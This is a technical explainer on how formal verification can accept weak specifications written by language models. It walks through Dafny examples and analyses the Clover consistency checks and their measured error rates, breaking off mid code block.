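# Checking model-written specifications with consistency tests and language-model critics

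## Why verified code still needs its specification checked

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of its behaviour on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. The description is called the program's *specification* and consists of formal conditions on its inputs and outputs. A *verifier* is a tool that proves, largely automatically, that the code meets those conditions on every permitted input. Research on code written by language models relies mostly on a few such tools, including Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, which checks programs in a subset of Rust.

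A proof of this kind shows that the code matches its specification. It cannot show that the specification captures what the user wanted, because the user's request is not part of the proof. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) links this gap to Barry Boehm's 1984 distinction between verification (building the product right) and validation (building the right product). Language models make the gap more pressing because they now write the specifications as well as the code.

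### The parts of a verified program

The Dafny method below finds the largest number in an array. It follows an example in *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), with the names and wording changed.

```
// Finds the largest number in a non-empty array.
method Largest(nums: array<int>) returns (top: int)
  requires nums.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < nums.Length ==> nums[j] <= top
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < nums.Length && nums[j] == top
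{
  top := nums[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < nums.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= nums.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> nums[j] <= top
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < n && nums[j] == top
  {
    if nums[n] > top { top := nums[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The comment on the first line is the *docstring*, a plain-language description of the code that Dafny ignores. The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which must hold before anyone calls the method. Here, the array must have at least one element because an empty array has no maximum. The two `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which must hold when the method returns. The first is that `top` is at least as large as every element, and the second is that `top` is itself one of the elements. The preconditions and postconditions, which Sun and colleagues call annotations, together make up the specification.

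The `invariant` lines are part of the proof. A *loop invariant* is a condition that holds when the loop begins and after each pass. The verifier needs one because it cannot try every possible number of passes. Dafny instead proves that the condition holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, `n` equals `nums.Length`, so the last two invariants become the two postconditions.

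A mistake in an invariant normally makes the proof fail, so the author gets an error message, but the proof may well succeed despite a mistake in a postcondition.

### An empty list that counts as sorted

A *weak specification* is one that some program violating the user's request would also satisfy. The standard illustration, which Amster and colleagues use, is sorting. Suppose the request is to sort a list, and the specification has a single postcondition, that the output be in increasing order. In Dafny:

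```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The body ignores its input and returns an empty list, yet it still passes verification. The postcondition applies to every pair of positions in `r`, and an empty list has no pairs, so the postcondition is vacuously true. The verifier would report the same success for a real sorting routine.

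The specification doesn't require the output to hold the same items as the input. Leino's *Developing Verified Programs with Dafny* includes this condition in a method that sorts three integers. The results must be in order and form the same multiset as the inputs. A multiset is a collection in which repeats count but order doesn't. Adding `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)` to the method above makes Dafny reject the empty list.

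Preconditions can have the same defect. If the precondition of `Largest` were `nums.Length == 1`, the body `top := nums[0]` would verify, though it fails on nearly every array a user would care about. If no input satisfies the precondition, any body verifies.

Verifying code that calls a method sometimes exposes a weakness in the method's specification. Dafny reasons about a call using only the called method's specification, not its body. The Dafny project's introductory guide gives the example of an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. Dafny cannot prove in a caller that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because a body that always returns 0 would meet the same postcondition. Leino writes small verified callers to see whether a specification is strong enough to be useful. But somebody has to write the caller and know what should be provable in it,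 and a method that a model produces on request usually comes without one.

An incomplete specification is not necessarily weak. Leino gives an example of a method that copies the elements of a tree into an array, with a specification that leaves open their order and how many times each one appears. He treats the strength of a specification as an engineering choice that trades assurance against effort. If the user does not care about the order, leaving it open is not a mistake. A specification is weak only relative to what somebody asked for, so it matters where the statement of that request comes from.

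### The requirement and the docstring

The *requirement* is the user's own plain-language statement of what the program should do. The docstring may be that same text, copied above the method, or a model may have written it. Sun and colleagues assume in their main setting that a precise description of the desired behaviour already exists. They also allow for a model to write whichever of the docstring, specification and code are missing, for example when adding specifications to an existing codebase.

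In the sorting example, a model that writes the weak postcondition might also write the docstring "Returns a list in increasing order." The docstring matches the specification exactly, so comparing the two reveals no error. The error shows up only in a comparison with the original request, which was to sort *this* list.

A check that catches mismatches between a docstring and a specification can catch departures from the user's intent only to the extent that the docstring expresses that intent. The docstrings do express it in the test programs of Sun and colleagues, where people wrote and checked them by hand. Amster and colleagues reuse those programs and treat the docstring as the requirement. But if one model writes the docstring, specification and code from a single reading of the request, one misreading can affect all three.

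### Why models write specifications, and which ones survive

Models are asked to write specifications mainly to save labour. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, say that little software is formally verified because verification takes far more human work than ordinary programming, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) singles out the effort of writing the specification. Existing tools already largely automate turning code into logic and searching for the proof, but writing the specification still needed an expert. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed that a model asked for code should also produce a specification. A shortage of examples is another reason. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, found fewer than ten public repositories of Verus code, so they had a model generate verified programs,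 including the specifications.

The obvious way to run such a system is to sample many candidates and keep those that verify. According to Amster and colleagues, the specification generators SpecGen and AutoSpec do this. But Bursuc and colleagues point out that each added postcondition must be proved, while each added precondition can be assumed in the proof. Other things equal, a candidate with few postconditions and many preconditions is therefore more likely to pass than one that covers the whole requirement.

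*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verified code has an incomplete specification. Four language models each wrote a specification and then matching code for 400 programming problems, divided equally among C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the researchers listed by hand the obligations that the requirement implies and hid the list from the models. An automatic logical test decided whether the model's specification covered each obligation. On average, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% both verified and had a specification that covered every obligation. Nearly four in ten verified programs therefore had a specification that failed this test. The true share of incomplete specifications may be somewhat lower, because the test gives no credit for a specification it cannot parse.

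The number of verified programs that lack full coverage depends heavily on the language. With Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four models, 79 of the 100 Python programs verified and 76 also had full coverage. In C, where a specification must also deal with pointers and state which parts of memory the code may change, 73 verified and 30 also had full coverage.

Their results also bear on the bias of the filter. When Qian and colleagues had the models list the constraints in the requirement before formalising them, average coverage rose for every model in every language, but in several cases fewer programs verified. For one model on Rust, coverage rose from 0.70 to 0.76 while the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. The researchers note that needless complexity in the new specifications may explain part of the drop. Repairing the code does little to improve the specification.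 For DeepSeek V3.2 on C, several rounds of repair guided by the verifier's error messages raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also covered the requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

Other studies find the same weakness. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of successful solutions, five for each language and data source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their originals. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) studies assertions, which are conditions placed inside the code. It gives the example of `len(intervals) >= 0`, which a model may produce but which is true of every list. In that work, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, now an old model, scored 0.63 for assertions that hold on correct runs and 0.26 for assertions strong enough to reject faulty variants.

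Newer and more capable agents also have trouble writing correct specifications. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixing real software issues gained nothing from writing their own specification and verifying the fix against it. Giving them a correct specification raised the share of issues they resolved from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the formal tool. Part of that gain came from a hint, included with the specification, about which functions to change. Agents given the specification still resolved 6.9 percentage points more issues on average than agents given only the hint.

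### Two families of check and their errors

If a trusted specification already exists, one can compare the model's version with it by logic, as Qian and colleagues in effect do. But usually nobody has written one, and the remaining checks fall into two families. A *reconstruction check* has a model rebuild one artifact from another, such as the code from the specification alone, and then applies an *equivalence test* to see whether the result means the same as the original. Clover, the system of Sun and colleagues, combines five of these checks with an ordinary verifier run. Stanford AI Lab's *Clover* post describes this as trading correctness for the "more accessible problem of consistency checking". A *critic* is a fixed rule or a model that rejects specifications or programs in a generation pipeline, and AlphaVerus uses several to filter out trivial ones. Both families often depend on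 a *judge*, a language model that decides whether two artifacts say the same thing.

Any such check can pass a wrong or weak specification (a *false acceptance*) or fail a correct one (a *false rejection*). Sun and colleagues call these false positives and false negatives, respectively, using "positive" to mean that the check approved the program. Readers used to alarms and medical tests may expect the reverse.

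A low rate of false acceptances or false rejections doesn't by itself show that a check is good. Used alone to check specifications, the verifier accepts every correct specification whose code it can prove, but it also accepted all the altered programs that Sun and colleagues built to mislead it. A check that rejects everything has no false acceptances. Real checks tend to make both errors. When Amster and colleagues showed a model the requirement and the Dafny specification side by side, the model disputed 20% of the faithful specifications and missed a quarter of the cases in which someone had altered the requirement.

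What a user of the check mostly wants to know is how many of the accepted specifications are weak. Let *w* be the share of weak specifications going in, *α* the rate at which the check accepts weak ones, and *β* the rate at which it rejects correct ones. The weak share among those accepted is then

wα / (wα + (1 − w)(1 − β)).

If 100 verified programs included 38 with weak specifications, roughly the proportion that Qian and colleagues found, a check that wrongly accepts 10% of weak specifications and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones would pass about 4 weak and 50 correct specifications. About 7% of those it passed would be weak. A stricter check that wrongly accepts 5% and wrongly rejects 60% would pass about 2 weak and 25 correct specifications, half as many in total, and about 7% would still be weak.

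Retries raise the chance that a check will accept a weak specification. Many pipelines have the model try again after a rejection, and a high rate of false rejection means more tries. If the model writes a weak specification every time it attempts a problem, a check that wrongly accepts 5% of weak specifications has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one in 20 attempts, assuming its errors are independent from one attempt to the next.

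## How the six Clover checks work

Clover, by Sun and colleagues, starts from a program that already has a docstring, a specification and code. It checks each pair of these in both directions, which makes six checks, and the program must pass them all. One check runs the verifier, and the other five are reconstruction checks. The procedure is the same whether a person or a model wrote the program. In the main experiments, GPT-4 did all the reconstruction and Dafny did all the proving.

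Clover is based on the hypothesis that if a program passes all six checks, its code meets its specification, its specification covers everything the code does, and its docstring describes both accurately.

### One verifier run and five reconstructions

In the names of the checks, "anno" stands for annotation, Clover's word for the specification, and "doc" stands for docstring.

| Check | Starting material | What the model writes | Equivalence test | Fault it should expose |
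|---|---|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | code and specification | nothing | none; Dafny attempts a proof | code that violates its specification |
| anno-complete | specification | code | same outputs on five inputs | a specification too weak to determine the code |
| doc2anno | docstring | specification | Dafny lemma | a condition missing from the specification, or one too many |
| anno2doc | specification | docstring | a model's yes or no | a docstring that omits or contradicts part of the specification |
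| doc2code | docstring | code | same outputs on five inputs | a vague docstring, or code that does something else |
| code2doc | code | docstring | a model's yes or no | a docstring that misdescribes the code |

Anno-sound relies on a proof and uses no language model, so code that violates its specification cannot pass. Clover could instead have had the model reconstruct the specification from the code, but a proof is more reliable, and GPT-4 was weak at that task. When Sun and colleagues had it write preconditions, postconditions and invariants from code alone, it succeeded on 28 of 60 programs at the first try. However, anno-sound does not catch weak specifications.

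Anno-complete targets weak specifications most directly. The model gets the specification and the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) and has to write the body. If the specification for a sorting method requires only an ordered result, the model may write a body that returns an empty list, and the outputs will differ from those of a real sorting routine. But the model may also guess the intent and write a real sort, which lets the weak specification through this check. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could sometimes produce the correct code from an incomplete specification or docstring.

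In doc2anno the model works from the docstring instead. It is prompted to write the weakest preconditions and the strongest postconditions, so that the specification accepts as many inputs as possible and constrains the result as much as possible. This works against the bias of filters that keep whatever verifies. If the original specification omits a condition that the docstring implies, the rebuilt one should contain it, and the two will not be equivalent. They will also differ if the original has a precondition that the docstring does not support.

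For anno2doc, the model describes the specification in plain language without the docstring in its input. If the input doesn't include the user's requirement in any other form either, the description is a *back-translation*, which some later methods compare directly with the requirement. For the weak sorting specification, the description would be something like "returns a list in increasing order", with no mention of the items in the original list. The check can also catch vague docstrings that doc2anno misses. Given a vague docstring, the model may generate a complete specification that happens to match the original, so doc2anno passes. A description of the specification should then be more precise than the docstring, and the judge may detect the difference.

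The remaining checks compare the docstring with the code. For doc2code, the model writes the method from the docstring. For code2doc, it describes what the code does, leaving out implementation details. Preconditions, such as a requirement that an array not be empty, are part of the specification and would be missing from the code alone, so Sun and colleagues insert them into the body as `assert` statements. They also count loop invariants as code, since an invariant has no meaning apart from its loop. The code given to the model for code2doc therefore includes the invariants, which often come close to stating the postconditions, so the model may be able to write a good docstring without working out what the loop does.

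Neither doc2code nor code2doc involves the postconditions. If the only error is a postcondition that is too weak, only anno-complete, doc2anno and anno2doc of the six checks can expose it.

### How Clover decides that two artifacts match

Each kind of artifact has its own equivalence test, and the tests differ greatly in strength.

To check that two specifications are equivalent, Clover has Dafny prove the equivalence as a lemma, a logical statement with a proof but no program to run. The code below compares two specifications of a method that returns the largest element `m` of an array `a`. It follows the template of Sun and colleagues, with the names changed. "Old" marks the original specification and "New" marks the one the model rebuilt.

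```
predicate PreOld(a: array<int>, m: int)
  reads a
{ a.Length >= 1 }

predicate PreNew(a: array<int>, m: int)
  reads a
{ a.Length > 0 }

lemma SamePre(a: array<int>, m: int)
  ensures PreOld(a, m) <==> PreNew(a, m)
{ }

predicate PostOld(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires PreOld(a, m)
  reads a
{ (forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> m >= a[j]) &&
  (exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && m == a[j]) }

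predicate PostNew(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires PreOld(a, m)
  reads a
{ (forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m) &&
  (exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m) }

lemma SamePost(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires PreOld(a, m)
  requires PreNew(a, m)
  ensures PostOld(a, m) <==> PostNew(a, m)
{ }
```

A predicate is a named condition, and `<==>` means "if and only if". The lemma `SamePre` states that the two preconditions admit the same inputs. `SamePost` states that on those inputs the two postconditions allow the same results. A person could write proof steps in the braces after each lemma, but Clover leaves them empty, so Dafny has to find the proof unaided.

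Sun and colleagues call this test exact, but only a pass is conclusive. If Dafny proves both lemmas, the specifications are equivalent. If it fails, they may differ, or the proof may be too hard. Their example is `only_once`, a method that returns `true` in `b` exactly when `key` occurs once in an array. The original postcondition counts occurrences by turning the array into a multiset:

```
b <==> multiset(a[..])[key] == 1
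```

The rebuilt one speaks of positions. It requires that some position hold `key` and that no two positions both hold it:

```
b <==> (exists p :: 0 <= p < a.Length && a[p] == key) &&
       (forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < a.Length && a[p] == key ==> a[q] != key)
```

These mean the same thing, but Dafny cannot prove that with an empty lemma body. A proof has to connect an item's count with the positions where it appears, which usually takes an explicit induction over the array. In the results of Sun and colleagues, `only_once` failed doc2anno on a single run and again when they allowed ten. Extra runs help only if the model happens to phrase the condition in a way that Dafny can match with the original.

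For code, Clover runs the original and the rebuilt method on five inputs chosen for that program and compares the outputs. If only one output is correct for each permitted input, a mismatch proves that the methods are not equivalent. Agreement on five inputs does not prove that they are equivalent. For example, a rebuilt method for finding an array's maximum could skip the last element and still return the right answer whenever the maximum is elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call the test imprecise but sufficient for programs of textbook difficulty. For harder programs, they suggest formal equivalence checking or concolic testing, which runs a program on actual inputs and uses a logical solver to find further inputs that reach other branches.

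Docstrings can't be compared through proofs or outputs, so GPT-4 judges whether two docstrings describe exactly the same functional behaviour and answers yes or no. Sun and colleagues make this call separately from the one that wrote the new docstring, so the earlier exchange is not in its context, but both calls use the same model with the same biases. GPT-4 can err in both directions, but it tends to answer yes. They report that it often missed omitted or added information unless the two texts contradicted each other outright. This is a serious drawback for finding weak specifications, because a weak specification usually omits something in the docstring without contradicting it.

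### The maxArray example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the procedure with `maxArray`, the method on which `Largest` in the previous section is modelled.

1. **anno-sound.** Dafny verifies the method with its loop invariants, precondition and two postconditions.

2. **anno-complete.** GPT-4 gets the specification with a neutral method name and an empty body:

   ```
   method foo(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
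     requires a.Length >= 1
     ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
     ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m
   { // to be filled in
   }
   ```

It writes a loop that starts at index 0, where the original starts at 1, and replaces `m` whenever it finds a larger element. The new code has no invariants, so Dafny could not verify it, but the check requires only that the code compile and give the same five outputs as the original. The code does both on the first try.

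3. **doc2anno.** From a docstring asking for the maximum value in the array, GPT-4 writes the precondition `a.Length > 0` and two postconditions that differ from the originals only in form. Dafny proves both lemmas. The prompt had told the model not to assume that an input array is non-empty. GPT-4 rightly did so anyway.

4. **anno2doc.** GPT-4 describes the specification as returning the maximum, and adds that this value is at least as large as every element and is itself in the array. The judge accepts this as equivalent to the much shorter original docstring.

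5. **doc2code.** GPT-4 writes a method from the docstring alone, and its outputs match those of the original.

6. **code2doc.** GPT-4 describes the body, and the judge finds the description equivalent to the docstring.

Now suppose that the specification lacks its second postcondition, which requires `m` to be an element of the array. Dafny still verifies the code. For anno-complete, the model has to write a method that returns some number no smaller than any element. The obvious choice is the maximum, so the check may well pass. The docstring has not changed, so in doc2anno the model should again write both postconditions. Dafny then cannot prove `SamePost`, because a value larger than every element satisfies the weak specification but not the rebuilt one. In anno2doc, the judge would have to detect that "at least as large as every element" is weaker than "the maximum", and it tends to miss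 omissions of this kind. doc2code and code2doc give the same results as before, so in this example the rejection depends largely on doc2anno.

### Tries, repeated runs and method names

GPT-4 often wrote Dafny that did not compile. According to Sun and colleagues, it almost always left out a required `reads` clause, which declares the memory that a specification depends on, and it followed rules that newer versions of Dafny had dropped. To keep syntax errors from causing false rejections, Clover gives the model up to three tries at writing code or a specification and returns the compiler's error messages after each failure. For doc2anno, it compiles the new specification with an empty method body.

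In Sun and colleagues' pseudocode, these tries end at the first version that compiles, and only that version goes to the equivalence test, so the model gets one chance to match the original. For docstrings, which don't need to compile, the model writes three versions, and the check passes if the judge accepts any of them. The judge, which leans towards yes, therefore has three chances to accept a mismatch.

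In doc2code, the model receives error messages only from the compiler, because the verifier's messages would reveal parts of the specification, and the code is supposed to come from the docstring alone. The published account is not quite consistent about anno-complete. The pseudocode and the worked example mention the compiler, but the description of doc2code implies that anno-complete uses the verifier's messages.

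Clover can also repeat every check *k* times and count it as passed if any run succeeds. Sun and colleagues report results for *k* = 1 and *k* = 10. A program can therefore pass without passing all six checks in the same run. With *k* = 10, each of the two docstring checks may give the judge as many as 30 new docstrings. Repetition reduces false rejections caused by an unlucky reconstruction, but it also gives a faulty program more chances to pass.

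A descriptive method name can reveal the task. If `maxArray` appears above a specification that omits a condition, the model can infer the missing condition from the name, and anno-complete will pass a specification that is too weak. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the names with neutral ones such as `foo`. Their printed input for doc2anno still has `maxArray` in the signature, but this does less harm because the docstring already describes the task. Input and output names can still give hints, as `key` does in `only_once`.

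The Clover paper also considers a simpler version with only a docstring and code. The paper says this version would probably catch some inconsistencies, but a docstring is not precise enough to establish that the code is correct.

### What Clover requires of a program

Clover compares outputs, so each of the three artifacts must determine a single result for every permitted input. The specification of Leino's tree-copying method, for example, leaves the order of the elements open. From that specification, a model could write a correct method that returns the elements in a different order from the original. The outputs would then differ, and anno-complete would reject the specification even if the user does not care about the order. Clover therefore applies a stricter standard than the definition of a weak specification, which depends on what the user asked for. It cannot detect whether a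 specification leaves something open deliberately or by mistake.

The method must also stand alone, without helper functions. Every program in CloverBench, the set of 60 small Dafny programs that Sun and colleagues wrote to test the system, is a single method of this kind, and the prompts tell the model not to write helpers. This excludes a good deal of ordinary Dafny. For example, Dafny has no built-in notation for the sum of an array, so a specification that uses one normally relies on a user-defined recursive function. If the model rebuilt such a specification with its own version of the function, Dafny would have to prove that the two definitions agree, which it often cannot do without help.

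Sun and colleagues also considered an outside set of 50 Dafny programs, translated by hand from Python, but these requirements ruled out 17 of them. Fifteen needed helper functions or predicates, and two had docstrings that did not determine a unique output. Each program also needs suitable test inputs. CloverBench includes them, but a user checking new code would have to supply or generate them. A script produces the lemma templates.

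### A probability model for one reconstruction

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a reconstruction check should separate consistent pairs from inconsistent ones. The argument covers one check at a time, such as doc2anno.

Sort all possible specifications into classes, so that two specifications belong to the same class if they are logically equivalent. Given a docstring, the model may produce many different specifications, some more probable than others. Add up the probabilities within each class. Sun and colleagues assume that one class has a higher total than any other, and this is the model's *most likely class* for that docstring. The check draws one specification from the model and accepts the pair if the draw falls in the same class as the original specification. Five quantities describe how well this works:

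- c₁ is the probability, for a consistent pair, that the original specification belongs to the most likely class. It should be close to 1.
- c₀ is the same probability for an inconsistent pair. It should be close to 0.
- l is a lower limit on how often the model's output falls in the most likely class. It need not be high, and Sun and colleagues suggest 30% as an example.
- u is an upper limit on how often the output falls in any other single class. It should be tiny.
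- p_c is the probability that a pair respects the relevant limit, l or u. It should be close to 1.

The model may therefore be wrong most of the time, so long as its errors scatter over many classes and rarely repeat.

Let A be the probability that the check accepts a consistent pair, and R the probability that it accepts an inconsistent one. The first bound is

A ≥ l · p_c · c₁.

The original is in the most likely class with probability c₁. In that case the class obeys the lower limit with probability at least p_c, and the draw then falls in it with probability at least l. The second bound is

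R ≤ u · p_c · (1 − c₀) + (1 − p_c)(1 − c₀) + c₀.

The final c₀ covers inconsistent pairs whose specification is in the most likely class, and the bound counts all of these as accepted. The other two terms cover pairs whose specification is outside that class. The check accepts these with probability at most u if the upper limit holds, and the bound counts them as accepted if it doesn't.

If l = 0.3, p_c = 0.95, c₁ = 0.95, c₀ = 0.02 and u = 0.01, then A is at least 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.27, and R is at most 0.009 + 0.049 + 0.020, or about 0.08. The check might reject nearly three quarters of the consistent pairs, but it would still accept consistent pairs at more than three times the rate of inconsistent ones.

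Repeating the draws widens the gap between the two bounds. With ten independent draws, at least one falls in a class of probability 0.3 about 97% of the time. By the same reasoning, the lower bound on A rises to about 0.88, while the upper bound on R rises only to about 0.16. The bound on R depends heavily on u, and if u were 0.05, it would be about 0.12 for one draw and 0.44 for ten. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that u may not be negligible in practice. A model that makes the same mistake repeatedly would raise u, and c₀ would grow if the model that wrote a faulty specification repeated its misreading when rebuilding it.

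The argument also assumes a perfect equivalence test. Dafny's lemma comes closest, since its only errors are false rejections. The assumption fails for anno2doc and code2doc, because a judge that overlooks omissions can accept a new docstring from the wrong class, and the bound on R does not account for such errors. Sun and colleagues left them out because the error rate depends on which pairs of texts reach the judge, which in turn depends on both the programs and the model.

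The mathematical model also assumes that an artifact is consistent with at most one class of the other kind. This is reasonable for docstrings and specifications that each determine a single behaviour. It does not suit anno-complete when the specification is weak, because programs that behave differently can all satisfy that specification. Sun and colleagues estimate A and R from their experiments but give no value of R for anno-complete, explaining that such gaps mark cases that violate the model's assumptions. The mathematics therefore offers no support for anno-complete, the check aimed most directly at weak specifications.

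One also cannot multiply the bounds to get a bound for all six checks, because the checks are not independent. Sun and colleagues found that on correct programs the product of the six separate acceptance rates was 0.59, while the share that passed all six was 0.75. Easy programs tend to pass every check, and hard ones fail several at once. Check results on faulty programs may be correlated in the same way. If a subtle flaw that escapes one check is likely to escape the others, the product of the false acceptance rates will underestimate how often all six checks accept a faulty program. Without independence, one can say only that the six checks together accept a given kind of faulty program no more often than the strictest of them does alone.

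## How well the Clover checks separated correct programs from altered ones

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on the 60 programs of CloverBench and on altered versions of them. The results date from 2023 and 2024 and are for GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) when it ran each check once, and 52 (87%) when it ran each check ten times and required only one pass per check. It rejected all 240 altered programs in both settings. How informative this result is depends on what Sun and colleagues altered and which checks rejected the altered programs.

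### The altered programs

An alteration can affect the docstring, the specification or the code, any two of them, or all three. Sun and colleagues numbered these seven combinations C1 to C7 and used four of them.

| Class | What they changed | What they left correct |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | the docstring, made stronger or weaker | specification and code |
| C2 | the specification, made weaker | docstring and code |
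| C3 | the specification and docstring, both made weaker so that they still agree | code |
| C6 | the specification and code, changed so that the code still verifies | docstring |

Dafny verifies every program in these four classes, so only the five reconstruction checks can reject them. Sun and colleagues left out C4, which changes only the code, and C5, which changes the code and docstring, because the changed code would violate the original specification and Dafny would reject it.

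Amster and colleagues, who later reused C1, C2 and C6 to test a judge, reproduce two of the altered specifications. One is a C2 specification so weak that a method returning zero satisfies it. The other is for `remove_front`, which should remove the first element of an array, but the altered specification describes the array without its last element. In the released set of 62 programs, they also found four altered specifications reduced to clauses such as `modifies s`, which lists memory that the method may change and guarantees nothing about the result. Alterations this crude should be easy to detect.

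Sun and colleagues left out C7, in which all three artifacts change, because the result would be either nonsense or a correct program for some other task, and because they expected it to be easier to detect than the other classes. That expectation is reasonable if the changed artifacts are inconsistent with one another, but if they are consistent, the six checks have no inconsistency to detect. A later section discusses this case.

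### What each check rejected

The table gives the number of programs out of 60 that each check rejected, first with one run and then with ten.

| Check | Correct | C1 | C2 | C3 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| anno-complete | 7 / 3 | 7 / 3 | 26 / 16 | 26 / 21 | 33 / 27 |
| doc2anno | 9 / 7 | 57 / 54 | 60 / 60 | 44 / 30 | 60 / 60 |
| anno2doc | 0 / 0 | 42 / 34 | 24 / 13 | 24 / 4 | 42 / 27 |
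| code2doc | 2 / 0 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 | 51 / 43 | 43 / 40 |
| doc2code | 11 / 4 | 39 / 37 | 11 / 4 | 31 / 18 | 58 / 55 |

The paper gives the 24 rejections by anno2doc in C2 and C3 as 60%, but the correct figure is 40%. Its program-by-program results confirm the count of 24, so the acceptance rate of 0.4 it gives elsewhere for anno2doc on C2 should be 0.6.

C2 is the plainest test for weak specifications, because nothing else is wrong with the programs. Doc2anno rejected all 60. Code2doc rejected none, as expected, because it never uses the postconditions. Doc2code doesn't use them either. It rejected 11 programs, but it had also rejected the correct versions of the same 11, so the weak specifications didn't cause these rejections.

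Anno-complete, the check designed for this fault, did much worse. With one run it rejected 26 of the 60 weakened specifications, including those of all seven programs whose correct specifications it also rejected. With ten runs it passed 44 of the 60. The individual results suggest that GPT-4 often guessed what the specification left out. Anno-complete passed the weakened specifications of `bubble_sort`, `selectionsort` and `binary_search`, which are standard exercises, and rejected that of `return_seven`, where no convention would lead a model to the number seven. The pattern is not perfect, since Anno-complete also rejected the weakened specification of `max_array` but passed that of `min_array`.

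The two sorting programs show how much Clover depended on the doc2anno check. With a single run, the weakened versions passed anno-complete, anno2doc, code2doc and doc2code, and only doc2anno rejected them. The same was true of 19 of the 60 C2 programs. With ten runs, it was true of 35, so Clover without doc2anno would have accepted more than half of the weakened specifications.

Doc2anno achieved this result because the docstring was still correct, which gave GPT-4 a reliable description to work from, and because the equivalence test was a proof. A weakened specification could therefore pass only if GPT-4 left out exactly what the researchers had removed by hand. That never happened in these tests, but a specification that GPT-4 had itself weakened by misreading the description would be harder to catch.

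Doc2anno also caused most of the false rejections. With ten runs, Clover rejected eight correct programs, and seven of them failed doc2anno. Four of those seven, including `only_once`, failed no other check. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to GPT-4 writing invalid Dafny, and some to equivalences that Dafny could not prove.

Where only the docstring was wrong (C1), doc2anno and code2doc each rejected 57 of the 60 programs with one run and 54 with ten. With ten runs, each check rejected all six programs that the other accepted. In C6, where the code was wrong too, doc2code alone rejected 58 of the 60 with one run by testing the rebuilt code on five inputs.

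### When the docstring is weakened too

In C3, the docstring has the same gap as the specification, so doc2anno loses the mismatch that made it so effective, and a perfect doc2anno would accept all 60 pairs. Only the code still reflects the original task. Code2doc should detect that a description of the code contains more than the docstring does, while anno-complete and doc2code should produce code that behaves differently from the original, unless GPT-4 guesses the intent.

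No check rejected all 60. Code2doc came closest, rejecting 51 with one run and 43 with ten. Doc2anno rejected 44 with one run and 30 with ten, even though Sun and colleagues had written these docstrings and annotations to agree. GPT-4 may have gone beyond the vague docstring and written the full specification that such a task usually has. It may also have made a mistake, or Dafny may have missed an equivalence. The published counts do not separate these causes.

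The difference matters because some of the C3 programs failed no other check. With ten runs, 28 of the 60 failed only one check, which was code2doc for 16, doc2anno for ten and anno-complete for two. If GPT-4 had translated the vague docstrings of those ten programs literally and Dafny had confirmed the match, Clover would have accepted ten weak specifications. Three of the ten are altered versions of `even_list`, `modify_2d_array` and `only_once`, whose correct versions also failed doc2anno, so their rejection is not evidence that the check can detect a weak specification.

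The 16 that depended on code2doc relied on the lenient docstring judge, which passed 36 of the 60 C2 descriptions in anno2doc on the first run. The judge was stricter in code2doc for C3, perhaps because the code still contained its loop invariants and GPT-4 could copy details from them into its description.

### Why ten runs raise both kinds of acceptance

Since one pass in ten runs is enough, repeating a check makes both correct and faulty programs more likely to pass. If the runs are independent, a correct program that passes a check 60% of the time is almost certain to pass at least once in ten runs, and a faulty one that passes 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so.

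With ten runs instead of one, Clover accepted seven more correct programs and still accepted no altered ones. However, more altered programs came close to being accepted. For C3, the number that failed only one check rose from 3 to 28. The acceptance count doesn't show this because Clover rejects a program whether it fails one check or five.

The checks also tend to fail together, which explains why 75% of correct programs passed all six when only 59% would be expected to if the checks were independent. The 29 rejections were spread over only 15 correct programs, five of which failed three checks each. GPT-4 has to write Dafny in anno-complete, doc2anno and doc2code, so a program that needs unfamiliar syntax can fail all three. The gap was smaller with ten runs, where 87% of correct programs passed all six checks and 78% were expected to.

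Dependence between the checks can also make joint acceptance less likely. The individual acceptance rates for C3 with ten runs multiply to about 6%, so independent checks would be expected to accept three or four programs. None passed, because doc2anno rejected most of the programs that code2doc let through and anno-complete rejected the rest. This was fortunate for Clover, but doc2anno was rejecting pairs that were meant to agree, so the pattern may not recur elsewhere.

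### Programs that Sun and colleagues did not write

MBPP-DFY-50, the outside set of 50 Dafny programs mentioned in the previous section, contains no deliberately planted errors. Of the 33 programs that met Clover's requirements, Clover with ten runs accepted 24 and rejected nine. Six of the nine had real faults, and the other three were correct programs that failed the doc2anno check.

In four of the six, the specification had a precondition that the docstring did not support. Two docstrings said that an array could be empty, for example, while the specification required at least one element. The fault in the perfect-square program is subtler. Its specification, with the names changed, is:

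```
method IsSquare(n: int) returns (yes: bool)
  requires n >= 0
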